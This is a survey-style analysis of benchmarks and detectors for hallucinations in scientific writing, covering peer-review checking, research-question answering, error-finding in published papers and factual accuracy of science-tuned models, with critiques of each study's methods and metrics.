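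Scientific claims can have the same problem. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that a model that saw only the claims scored well above chance on SciFact, even though the dataset's negated claims were written to avoid words like "not". Models trained on automatically generated claims, including KBIN's, scored close to chance on SciFact's claims. This doesn't prove that the generated claims are free of clues, because their clues may differ from SciFact's.

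Careful dataset construction can nearly remove the advantage a model gains from seeing the claim alone. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a claim-only model scored 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label. The figures for *AmbiFC* (2021) were 62.2% and 60.5%. Using real-world claims does not guarantee this result. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) found that labels could be predicted from the claims in two such datasets, where the clues reflected political viewpoints. A scientific equivalent might be a claim that a supplement cures cancer, which a model could reject without reading the cited paper.

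### Five controls, in order

The cheapest checks come first, since a failure there can save the cost of the later ones.

1. Run a claim-only baseline. Train a simple classifier on the answers without the question or source, and keep both answers to a question together when dividing the data for training and testing. Compare its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label. Try a stronger classifier as well, because the six features reached an AUROC of only 0.578 on FEVER, where Schuster and colleagues' classifier found much stronger clues.

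2. Run a text-similarity baseline. Score every answer by its word overlap with the source, using the same formula for true and false answers. If this does about as well as the detector, the benchmark can't show that the detector does more than match words.

3. Match length and style. The best way is to have the same person or model write both the true and the false answers, with similar lengths. Otherwise, report results separately for short and long answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that reads internal activity. Its AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length bands, so length can't explain most of its success. It fell to 0.865 on the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 answers.

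4. Test on errors from an unseen generator. The test should include errors from a model or procedure that didn't supply the detector's training data. DRIFT scored 0.804 when trained and tested on HaluBench in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's transfer experiment, but the same probe scored 0.595 on TruthfulQA and 0.522 on RAGTruth. Check for shared items too. DRIFT's best transfer result, 0.725, was from HaluEval to HaluBench, which contains thousands of HaluEval's items.

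5. Keep some items private. Neither balanced wording nor a new error generator stops a model from remembering answers that it saw in training. Cleaning doesn't either, since all 476 remaining TruthfulQA pairs are public. Comparing scores on public and private items, as Artificial Analysis did, can reveal the problem. For trained detectors, testers should also exclude any dataset used in training, as *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) did with four datasets when it tested Lynx. New questions about a famous paper may not be private enough, because the model may remember the paper. Changing a result in the supplied text, and checking whether the detector's verdict changes with it, tests whether the detector is using the source or its memory.

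## Do detectors work on scientific text and on natural errors?

A detector can pass all five controls and still fail on other material. Scientific text may be harder to check because judging one sentence can require evidence from several parts of a long technical paper. Errors that arise by accident may also differ from the ones most tests plant on purpose. Either difference could explain a low score, so the most useful experiments change one and hold the other fixed.

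### Checking peer reviews against papers

*HalluPeer* tests detectors on synthetic errors in peer reviews of papers submitted to conferences. A claim in a review counts as hallucinated if the paper contradicts it or doesn't support it, so the labels record faithfulness to the paper. Opinions, such as a complaint that the paper is hard to follow, don't count as errors.

The benchmark covers 12,000 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and 38,063 reviews of them. Its builders planted errors as follows:

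1. Three language models split nine broad categories of error, including wrong numbers, overgeneralisation and exaggeration, into narrower types. People then merged the types that overlapped, which left 205. One of them is replacing the year of a citation.
2. A model kept only the reviews whose main points matched the meta-review, which sums up all the reviews of a paper. This was meant to exclude reviews that already contained errors.
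3. A model matched each sentence with suitable types of error. A sentence can have a number error only if it contains a number.
4. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrote the sentence to include the error.
5. The same model discarded any rewrite that meant the same as the original.

The last step doesn't check that the rewrite is false, so changing "large" gains to "enormous" ones would pass, even though a reader of the paper might accept either version.

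The table gives the MCC of several detectors on reviews from NeurIPS 2024. Half of the reviews contained a planted error, as did about a third of the single sentences. An MCC of 0 means the detector did no better than chance.

| Detector | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| True-NLI | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| seNtLI-style pipeline | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.02 | 0.26 |
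| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted with retrieved passages and worked examples | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The first four are general verifiers, built to judge whether a text supports a claim. On whole reviews, they scored 0.03 and the prompted model scored 0.24. On sentences, the best verifier scored 0.26 and the prompted model scored 0.61. Comparing the verifiers' 0.03 with the prompted model's 0.61 would exaggerate the difference between the methods, because those scores come from different tasks.

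Verifiers probably make some of these errors because the text they check mixes fact and opinion. No paper supports the statement that its own experiments are unconvincing, so a verifier that looks for support in the paper will flag that criticism even when it is legitimate.

A loose comparison suggests that prompted models lose less accuracy than verifiers do between general and scientific text. The two best checkers in Godbole and Jia's tests had a balanced accuracy of about 77% on mostly non-scientific documents. On HalluPeer's sentences, the published precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 64% for HHEM, a verifier, and 79% for GPT-5.2, a prompted model. The checkers and tasks also differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of scientific text.

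The worked examples in the prompt probably account for most of Qwen3-32B's improvement from 0.54, and retrieval added little. With the examples, the model scored 0.59 when it read the whole paper, 0.61 when it read passages found by keyword search, and 0.60 when the testers supplied the relevant evidence.

Whole reviews are harder to check because they average 27 sentences, which gives a detector more chances to go wrong. On single sentences, the prompted model with examples raised a false alarm about 13% of the time. If it checked each sentence of an average-length, error-free review separately, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one 98% of the time (1 − 0.87²⁷).

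Asking for one verdict on the whole review didn't solve this. GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the reviews with planted errors but also flagged about 73% of the error-free ones. Llama-3.3-70B flagged about 8% of the error-free reviews but caught 22% of those with errors. Their Matthews correlation coefficients (MCCs) were nearly identical, at 0.21 and 0.20.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples, in this case reviews with and without planted errors. It raised Qwen3-32B's score on whole reviews from 0.25 to 0.81. After fine-tuning, even Qwen2.5-3B, which has about a tenth as many parameters, beat every prompted model.

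Fine-tuning helped especially with exaggeration, an error that matters a great deal in science. When *HalluPeer* asked models to name the type of error in a false sentence, no prompted model had an F1 above 0.15 for exaggerations, while fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reached 0.87. Wrong numbers were much easier for prompted models, the best of which reached 0.73.

The gains also held when the test data changed. On whole reviews, a detector trained on NeurIPS and tested on ICLR had an MCC of 0.83, and one trained on ICLR and tested on NeurIPS had 0.72. When Mistral or Llama planted the errors instead of Qwen, F1 fell by at most about two points.

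*HalluPeer* takes this as evidence that the detector recognises false meanings and not quirks of style. That conclusion is too strong, because a language model wrote the benchmark's false sentences and people wrote the true ones. A detector could therefore do well by recognising machine-written sentences, whichever model wrote them. Replacing Qwen with Mistral would leave that clue in place. Including machine rewrites of true sentences that keep their meaning, like those in SciHallu, would remove it.

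### Answers to research questions

Two datasets contain answers to research questions, which are closer than peer reviews to what most scientists would want checked.

*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition organised by the publisher Elsevier. Its 488 questions came from the logs of Scopus AI, an assistant that answers from scientific abstracts, and were reworded by GPT-4o to protect users. Scopus AI then answered them, citing up to 20 abstracts per answer. Competitors received 4,592 claims from the answers and had to decide whether the abstracts supported, contradicted or did not settle each one.

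The questions are natural, but most of the errors are artificial because a language model altered a random 65% of the claims so that no type of error would be too rare. The published scores combine altered and untouched claims, so they don't show which kind detectors handle better.

*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) collects errors that models made by themselves. Researchers wrote 900 questions about award-winning papers on language processing, 100 in each of nine languages. Sixteen open models, most of them small, gave more than 7,000 answers. The models saw the paper's title and sometimes the start of its abstract, but not the full text, so the questions largely tested memory. Labellers marked each answer for factual errors and fluency, and only a fluent answer with a factual error counted as a hallucination.

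| | SciHal | CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Real ones from a research assistant's logs, reworded | Written by researchers for the dataset |
| Errors | A model altered 65% of the claims | All natural |
| Evidence for the detector | Up to 20 abstracts | The paper |
| Unit | Claim | Whole answer |
| Labels | Three, or eight in a harder version | Hallucination or not |
| Best overall score | 0.62 (weighted F1), or 0.47 with eight labels | 0.46 (macro-F1) |

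Weighted F1 averages each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is. Guessing the three SciHal labels at the rates they occur would score about 0.35, so a score of 0.62 is well above chance but far from reliable.

SciHal's test set is also much harder than an ordinary set of answers. One expert labelled every claim, and the organisers compared those labels with the output of Elsevier's own detector. The test set contains only claims where the two differed, which were about half of the total. A second expert labelled these disputed claims and agreed with the first on only 55% of them (kappa 0.297). Scored against the second expert's labels, the first expert's would have a weighted F1 of 0.54. A third expert read both opinions and settled the labels used in the competition, so systems could score above 0.54, but doubtful labels probably lower all the scores.

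One team's results show how much this selection affects scores. In *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025), a fine-tuned DeBERTa model scored 0.75 on claims held back from the training data, which includes many undisputed claims, but 0.58 on the public leaderboard.

Fine-tuning gave a smaller advantage here than in HalluPeer. Fine-tuned models won the competition with 0.62, but another team reached 0.56 by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash. Galimzianova and colleagues got only 0.45 from a prompted Qwen3-8B, but that is a much smaller model and its reasoning was turned off, so the result is weak evidence about prompting in general.

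One consequential error in their examples is the claim that all water sources are probably contaminated at harmful levels, when the cited abstracts had found antibiotics in engineered aquatic environments. All three of the team's systems labelled the claim supported, perhaps because many of its words match the abstracts.

The six ready-made detectors did no better than guessing on CAP. SelfCheckGPT had the highest overall macro-F1, 0.459, while a coin toss would score about 0.5 if the labels were balanced and somewhat less if they weren't. Languages other than English explain only part of the poor performance, since the best score in English was 0.503. Clumsy writing doesn't explain it either, since the best overall score on fluent answers alone was 0.530.

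The scoring method may have made the detectors look worse than they are. Most papers were too long for the detectors, so Sinha and colleagues split each paper into passages and used the highest hallucination score from any passage. A true answer would get a high score if even one passage failed to support it. In a smaller test, they gave the detectors only the section the labellers considered relevant. In English, this raised the F1 of one detector, HDM-2, by 0.118, but another, FAVA, did slightly worse.

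FAVA, which was trained on synthetic errors, scored 0.456 on CAP's natural ones. Synthetic training may not explain this low score, because the other five detectors rely on other methods or data and did about as badly or worse. HHEM was near chance both on CAP and on HalluPeer's whole reviews, where the errors are synthetic, so unfamiliar kinds of error can't be the only problem for ready-made detectors. Long, specialised sources also seem to cause trouble.

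CAP also shows that the choice of questions affects the error rate. Models hallucinated on 92 of 121 questions about quantities (76%), compared with 14 of 40 yes-or-no questions (35%). A paper's citation count made no significant difference. In FActScore, by contrast, ChatGPT made far more errors about obscure people. However, CAP contains only award-winning papers, so even its least-cited ones may be fairly well known.

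### Where the errors come from

Belikova and Rykov divide benchmarks into natural, semi-natural and synthetic types, which helps explain why a score on one type may not predict a score on another.

| Type | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | RAGTruth, CAP | The number and kind of errors vary between models |
| Semi-natural | PsiloQA, which withholds the text needed to answer | Errors caused by the chosen conditions are too common |
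| Synthetic | HaluEval, HalluPeer | Errors reflect the procedure that made them |

Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B as

S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)]

where ℓ is the correct label, ℓ̂ is the detector's label and μ is the measure that compares them. E is the average over the benchmark's examples. Replacing natural errors with synthetic ones changes the examples in that average, so the score can change even if the detector and the measure stay the same.

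They warn that performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones, but they don't report how detectors score on each type.

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the same detectors on both, though in a different kind of material, mathematical models that language models had written from descriptions of planning problems. A typical error is to allow fractions of something that comes only in whole units, such as trucks. One detector checked everything in a single call to a language model, while the other, also called OptArgus, divided the work among four specialised agents.

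| Test set | Measure | Single call | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484 correct cases | Share with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 cases with one planted error | Share where the top finding names the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| 6,292 natural outputs of 13 models | F1 for whether there is an error | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The detector that did better on planted errors also did better on natural ones. With only two detectors, this is weak evidence that rankings carry over. The rows use different measures, so subtracting one from another wouldn't show how much harder the natural errors were.

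The natural errors were also spread very unevenly across types. Of the 83 error types that Li, Guo and colleagues listed, 18 (22%) concern the objective, the quantity that the planner wants to maximise or minimise. In the natural outputs, only 92 of 2,464 category labels (4%) were for the objective. A benchmark that planted equal numbers of every type would therefore give these errors far too much weight.

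User feedback on Scopus AI shows a similar mismatch. In 136 responses, the most common problem was that an answer missed the main concept (34.6%). Factually incorrect answers and overly general answers each made up 21.3%. Errors created by swapping a name or a number would represent only a small part of what these users disliked.

### Natural errors in 1,161 reviews

*HalluPeer* provides the most direct test, on scientific material, of detectors trained on synthetic errors. Two experts compared 1,161 authentic NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20 of the reviews. *HalluPeer* then tested several prompted models on these reviews, along with its own detectors, which were trained only on errors planted in ICLR 2024 reviews.

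| Model | Reviews with errors caught (of 20) | Error-free reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |

Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged all 20 reviews that contained an error, but it also flagged 252 that did not, a false positive rate of 22.1%. Because errors were so rare, its precision was only 7% (20 of 272 flagged reviews).

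A separate check suggests that few of those alarms were real errors that the experts had missed. The builders ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 reviews, and experts inspected 200 of the passages or reviews it flagged. They confirmed 11 (5.5%) as errors. Some of the other alarms arose because a reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

Several of the confirmed errors look much like planted ones. One reviewer wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3, when the paper said Phi-2. Another wrote that a method minimises a quantity that it maximises. A detector trained on planted errors selected these cases, so the resemblance isn't strong evidence that natural errors are usually this simple.

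*HalluPeer* recommends using the fine-tuned detector for screening, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. Screening would reduce the number of reviews to read from 1,161 to 272. But if Claude Opus 4.7 made the final decision and gave the same verdicts as before, it would reject three of the 20 real errors, and the result would be no better than using Claude alone. Screening would therefore help find more errors only if a person read the flagged reviews. That person would have to read 252 more reviews than the 20 Claude flagged to find three more errors, or 84 for each additional error.

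These recall figures are all rough because they are based on only 20 errors. A detector that catches all 20 could have a true recall as low as about 83%, and one that catches 17 could have a true recall anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Claude's low false-alarm rate is much more certain, because it is based on 1,141 reviews.

### Mistakes in published papers

Corrected and retracted papers are another source of natural errors. The authors missed these errors, and often the reviewers did too, so they are a demanding test for detectors.

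Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used part of SPOT, a benchmark built from such papers. They chose 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

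PAT works in four stages:

1. One agent divides the paper into segments, such as theory and experiments.
2. It gives more computing time to the segments that look difficult.
3. Other agents check each segment closely, with the full paper available for context.
4. A final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented papers or theorems.

In one mathematical analysis paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of functions. PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

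The best result in the original SPOT paper was 21.1%. Jayaram and colleagues later reported a higher score, but newer models explain only part of the improvement because the grading also changed. SPOT's grader required exact keywords, while Jayaram and colleagues accepted any equivalent description of the error and had a member of their own team check each grade.

More seriously, they don't report how many false alarms there were on these papers. This matters because a tool that flagged every equation would find all 29 errors. They argue that a single automated check would have caught more than half of the errors before submission, but this assumes that authors could pick out the right warning. In their own example, a model raises ten possible issues per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, so ten runs give the reader about 100 issues to check for one real error.

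An earlier version of PAT, running on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, checked more than 4,700 submissions to two conferences, and 857 authors answered surveys about its feedback. The feedback was mostly or entirely factual according to 55.8% of respondents at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and 64.8% at ICML, a machine learning conference. Mistaken claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. Still, 11.6% of STOC respondents and 35.4% of ICML respondents said that PAT had found a substantial gap in their theory. Those who answered may have been unusually pleased or displeased, but false alarms were clearly common, and many authors found the tool useful.

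Building a larger test of this kind requires heavy filtering. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 papers whose authors had withdrawn them from a preprint server, apparently because of critical errors. The researchers removed the many papers whose withdrawal notices were too vague for grading, such as those that mentioned only "some mistakes". They also removed papers whose errors nobody could find by reading the text, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. They used a random fifth of the rest, 245 cases, as the test set.

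Retraction alone is a poor label for a factual error, because a paper retracted for plagiarism, for example, may contain nothing false. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked at notices for 12,651 retracted papers and found that only 27% cited errors or unreliable results. Others cited paper mills or manipulated peer review (22%), duplicated or manipulated images (17%), or plagiarism (11%).

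The same study estimates that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers are in peS2o, an open collection of papers used to train language models. A model may therefore have been trained on a paper used to test it. If its training data also included the retraction notice, it could recall the error from the notice instead of detecting it in the paper. If the data included only the paper, the model may have learned the false result as fact and be less likely to flag it.

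Tests that plant mistakes in papers, such as FLAWS, have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Planted mistake | Mistake that led to a correction or retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Number available | Thousands | Few with a clear description |
| Location | Known exactly | Depends on the notice |
| Rest of the paper | May still fit the correct version | Often fits the mistake, because the authors believed it |
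| Which mistakes are included | Those that the procedure can produce | Those that somebody noticed |
| Risk from memory | The model may recognise a change from the original | The model may remember the notice |

Planted mistakes could be easier to find if they clash with the rest of the paper, a risk that FLAWS reduces. Tests built from real mistakes may also be too easy, because they can only include mistakes that someone has noticed.

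Neither kind of test shows how a checker performs on ordinary papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) instead ran a language model on 2,500 randomly chosen papers already published by machine learning conferences and a journal. If experts check the errors it flags in such a sample, they can estimate precision under realistic conditions, but not recall, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain.

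### Whether synthetic training transfers

*HalluPeer* tested Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors from ICLR, on both synthetic and natural errors in NeurIPS 2024 reviews, which allows a fairly close comparison between the two. The false positive rate in the synthetic column follows from the published precision and recall.

| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with errors caught | 85% | 100% |
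| Error-free reviews flagged | 13% | 22% |
| Share of reviews that contain an error | 50% | 1.7% |
| Precision | 87% | 7% |

Precision fell from 87% to 7%, mostly because errors were rarer among the natural reviews than in the synthetic test, not because they were a different kind of error. With its detection and false positive rates from the synthetic test, the detector would have caught 17 of the 20 natural errors and raised about 145 false alarms, a precision of about 10%. The rest of the drop, from 10% to 7%, came from a higher false positive rate. One likely reason for the higher rate is that the builders had selected the error-free reviews in the synthetic test for their agreement with the meta-review, and ordinary reviews are messier.

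These results are evidence that training on synthetic errors transfers to natural ones. The detector was trained only on synthetic errors, and it caught all 20 natural ones. FactCC, also trained on synthetic errors, beat models trained on human-written claims at checking real summaries.

But fine-tuning contributed little to the detector's 20 out of 20 on natural errors, because the same model caught 19 without it. On planted errors, fine-tuning raised the share caught from 61% to 85% and cut false alarms from about 36% to 13%. On natural errors, it cut false alarms from 29.5% to 22.1%. That reduction of a quarter is useful, but much smaller than the results on planted errors would suggest. One possible explanation is that the detector partly learned to recognise machine-written sentences, which would help it less on reviews that people wrote.

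Some of the apparent success on natural errors may come from other differences between the synthetic and natural tests. GPT-OSS-120B, which had no fine-tuning, flagged about four fifths of the error-free reviews in the synthetic test but only a third of those in the natural test. Both sets consist of human-written NeurIPS 2024 reviews, so such a large difference suggests that the prompts or the evidence supplied also differed.

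Results from other material are less encouraging. FAVA was near chance on CAP, and the DRIFT probe in *PARALLAX* lost most of its skill when it was applied to a different benchmark. HalluPeer's detector had an advantage because the natural errors it was tested on came from the same kind of document as its training data, and all of the documents concern machine learning. Belikova and Rykov observe that more training on labelled examples often makes a detector better on similar data but worse at transferring to other subjects. A detector trained on machine learning reviews might therefore do worse than a prompted model on, say, summaries of clinical trials.

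On current evidence, training on synthetic errors is a reasonable way to build a screening tool when natural errors are scarce. However, the tool's score on synthetic errors is a poor guide to what share of its alarms will be real. Running the tool on a few hundred ordinary documents and having an expert check what it flags gives a better estimate. For the HalluPeer detector, checking 200 alarms was enough to show that roughly one in 20 was real.

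## Do models that do well on general tests write accurately about science?

Someone who wants a model to write about science, rather than check a finished text, needs to know how many errors it will make. The easiest scores to find come from general tests such as SimpleQA and FACTS. There is fairly good evidence that these scores help identify the most accurate model when the general test sets a similar task, but poor evidence that they predict how often that model will be wrong.

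### SciFactCheck

SciFactCheck, the benchmark in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, has models write from memory about each of 2,500 concepts, such as flexible electronics and the gig economy. The concepts are divided equally among five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Most come from review papers with more than 100 citations, and the humanities ones come from an online encyclopedia of philosophy. For each concept, the model writes a paragraph of about 200 words, then responds to a second prompt for supporting references.

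The benchmark covers three types of error.

| Type | Meaning | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiability | No trustworthy source supports the claim | OpenFActScore, an open version of FActScore that checks claims against the review paper, and VeriScore, which searches the web |
| Overclaim | The claim overstates scope, exclusivity or certainty | How certain the wording sounds, and how much probability the model gave its own words |
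| Attribution | The reference is invented or wrong | CiteVal |

CiteVal has the same form as F1@K, but it counts references that exist instead of supported claims, and its target is five references, the median number the models listed. A model that lists ten references, four of them real, scores 0.53, while one that lists only two, both real, scores 0.57. A program looks for each title in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. A person checked 115 references by hand and found that the program had classified 104 correctly. But ten of the 35 or so real references had nothing to do with the concept, and CiteVal still gives them full credit.

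Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, had the best references of the 18 models, with a CiteVal of 0.45. It also had the lowest OpenFActScore, which means the review papers supported its paragraphs least. None of the 18 is a leading model today.

### Whether science training makes models less accurate

Seven of the models are general models that developers trained further on scientific text. SciFactCheck compares each with its original version. The table gives average scores, with the original version's before the arrow.

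| General model → science version | OpenFActScore | VeriScore | CiteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.604 → 0.629 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.594 → 0.549 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | – | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | – | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | – | 0.373 → 0.231 |
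| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | – | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.662 → 0.653 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

The paper concludes that science training degrades reliability for every type of error and in every field. Its own pairs support something weaker.

The citation scores fell in all seven pairs, which is the best evidence for the conclusion. However, the science version also listed fewer references in every pair. SciTulu-70B, for example, averaged 2.1 references, compared with 5.1 for its general counterpart. A short list lowers CiteVal even if every reference is real. The paper doesn't report the share of invented references separately, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from invented references and how much from shorter lists.

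Answer length seems to explain nearly all of the VeriScore differences. When an answer has fewer supported claims than K (19 here), its precision is F1@K × (T + K) / 2T, where T is its number of claims. Applying this to each model's average score and average number of claims gives a rough precision of 62% for Llama-3.1-8B and 63% for OpenScholar; 63% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for SciLitLLM; and 69% for both Tulu models. The paper credits OpenScholar's higher VeriScore to its design, which lets it search millions of papers, but OpenScholar may have scored higher only because it wrote more claims per paragraph.

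OpenFActScore fell by 2 to 7 points in five pairs and didn't change significantly in the two Tulu pairs. Across all the models, the general and science versions differ by 0.15 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal curve, a random paragraph from a general model would score higher than a random one from a science version about 54% of the time. With 2,500 prompts per model, even a difference this small is highly statistically significant.

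Only two of the seven pairs, S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B, support the paper's other main claim, that science versions are less confident internally but sound more certain. The three larger science versions became more confident internally.

The seven science versions also come from only four training programmes, which used different data and methods, so science training may not always do harm. But the results show that a model described as a science model isn't necessarily more accurate about science, and may be worse at citing it.

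### Two tools, one set of answers

OpenFActScore and VeriScore started from the same extracted claims, but the correlation between their scores on 15,000 answers was only 0.22, so either score accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The tools check the claims against different evidence and use different models to do it.

VeriScore and OpenFActScore agree much better about models than about individual answers. Across the eight models that have both scores, the Spearman correlation between their average scores is 0.90, because averaging over 2,500 answers removes most of the noise. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the models scored with VeriScore were deliberately chosen to include the pairs with the highest and lowest OpenFActScores. Still, a tool can rank models fairly well even if it is nearly useless for finding the bad paragraphs.

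Comparing the tools with people also gives reason for caution. Two annotators in each field read claims by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar, 958 in total. They decided whether each claim was specific enough to check and, if so, whether the review paper or web results supported it. All ten had a degree in the field, but only two had doctorates. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the decisions on whether claims were supported.

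| Field, and topics used | Between annotators | VeriScore and annotators | OpenFActScore and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences (medicine) | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Engineering (materials science) | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Physical sciences and mathematics (AI topics, mostly language and vision) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Arts and humanities | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
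| All | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

VeriScore seems to agree with an annotator almost as well as a second annotator does, but the comparison favours it because the annotators read the search results that VeriScore had found. In medicine, where the annotators agreed with each other most, VeriScore was well behind them. OpenFActScore was barely better than chance. One review paper can't cover everything true about a subject, so a tool that relies on a single review will reject many correct claims.

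The low agreement between people also makes any comparison with them uncertain. On video diffusion models, the two annotators agreed on 3 of 20 claims. Coin tosses would have produced about ten agreements, so the annotators must have been applying opposite standards. The claims in the physical sciences all concerned AI, so no physicist or chemist took part, and nobody knows how well these tools work for most of natural science.

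### Medical and biomedical answers

Medicine has more tests of long answers than other sciences, and its annotators may agree with each other more. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on four tasks: summarising medical papers, summarising biomedical papers for lay readers, answering biomedical questions using passages chosen by experts, and answering the same questions from memory.

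They checked the claims with FActScore, which used only Wikipedia, and with other methods that used the source document first and then Wikipedia for any claims the document didn't support. One of these other methods prompted GPT-4o mini for a verdict, another used a small entailment model, and a third accepted a claim only if both of the others did. Eight people with medical backgrounds also estimated what percentage of each answer was correct, for 20 answers per task.

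| Task | FActScore | GPT-4o mini | Entailment | Both must accept | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 54.8 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Lay summary | 52.5 | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Questions, with passages | 38.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Questions, from memory | 71.3 | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

By human estimates, models were much more accurate when given a document than when answering from memory. Counting a claim as correct only if both methods accepted it gave scores very close to these estimates for summaries but 31 points too low for answers from memory, probably because the entailment model rejects true details that the expert-chosen passages don't mention. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the combined method correlates best with expert judgments, but they compare averages for each task, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

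The choice of method also changed which model looked best. For GPT-4o mini's answers from memory, FActScore gave 41%, the entailment model 51% and the GPT-4o mini checker 96%. GPT-4o mini ranked fifth of six models with FActScore but first with the other two methods, including the one in which it judged its own answers.

Scores were higher on a larger test, *DAHL*, for which Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 8,573 exam-style questions from 2,519 biomedical papers. GPT-4o split each model's reply into single claims, and a small Llama model with web search judged them. GPT-4o scored 93.7%, and a version of Qwen-2 with only half a billion parameters scored 76.1%. In *FActBench*, medical annotators gave answers that models wrote from memory an average of 62.7%, so DAHL's checker may be lenient, although the two tests used different questions and models.

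Larger models usually score higher on DAHL, as general tests would lead one to expect. The gains become small at about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1 scored 86.3% with 8 billion parameters and only 87.3% with 70 billion. GPT-4o scored highest, but its lead is harder to interpret because it had been trained to answer questions, while the other models were tested before any such training.

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) puts false statements into prompts about health, finance and law, with confident openings such as "As we know". In a hypothetical health prompt, a user says that antibiotics cure colds and asks how long to take them. The 200 health prompts are built from claims that medical evidence supports, changed to make them false. A model passes if GPT-5-mini judges that its reply would let a reader recognise the false premise.

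Qwen3-80B corrected an average of 94.7% of the false premises across the three domains, after Szelestey and colleagues excluded empty and meaningless replies. This suggests that good models usually notice a bold falsehood in a question. It doesn't show that their own explanations are accurate, because a model needs to know only one fact to correct each premise.

### Research questions with checked citations

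*HalluHard*, a more demanding test, has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. GPT-5-mini wrote the 250 research questions from abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to support its claims with citations each time.

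For questions outside programming, a judge built on GPT-5-mini checks each sampled claim twice:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does the source support the claim?

The judge can open whole papers, including PDFs, whereas SAFE and VeriScore read only search snippets. This matters because a model can cite a real paper but invent a detail about it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the test's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

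A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. The table gives the percentage that failed.

| Model | Research questions, no search | Research questions, search | Medical guidelines, no search | Medical guidelines, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 87.3 | – | 83.8 | – |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3 | 52.6 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
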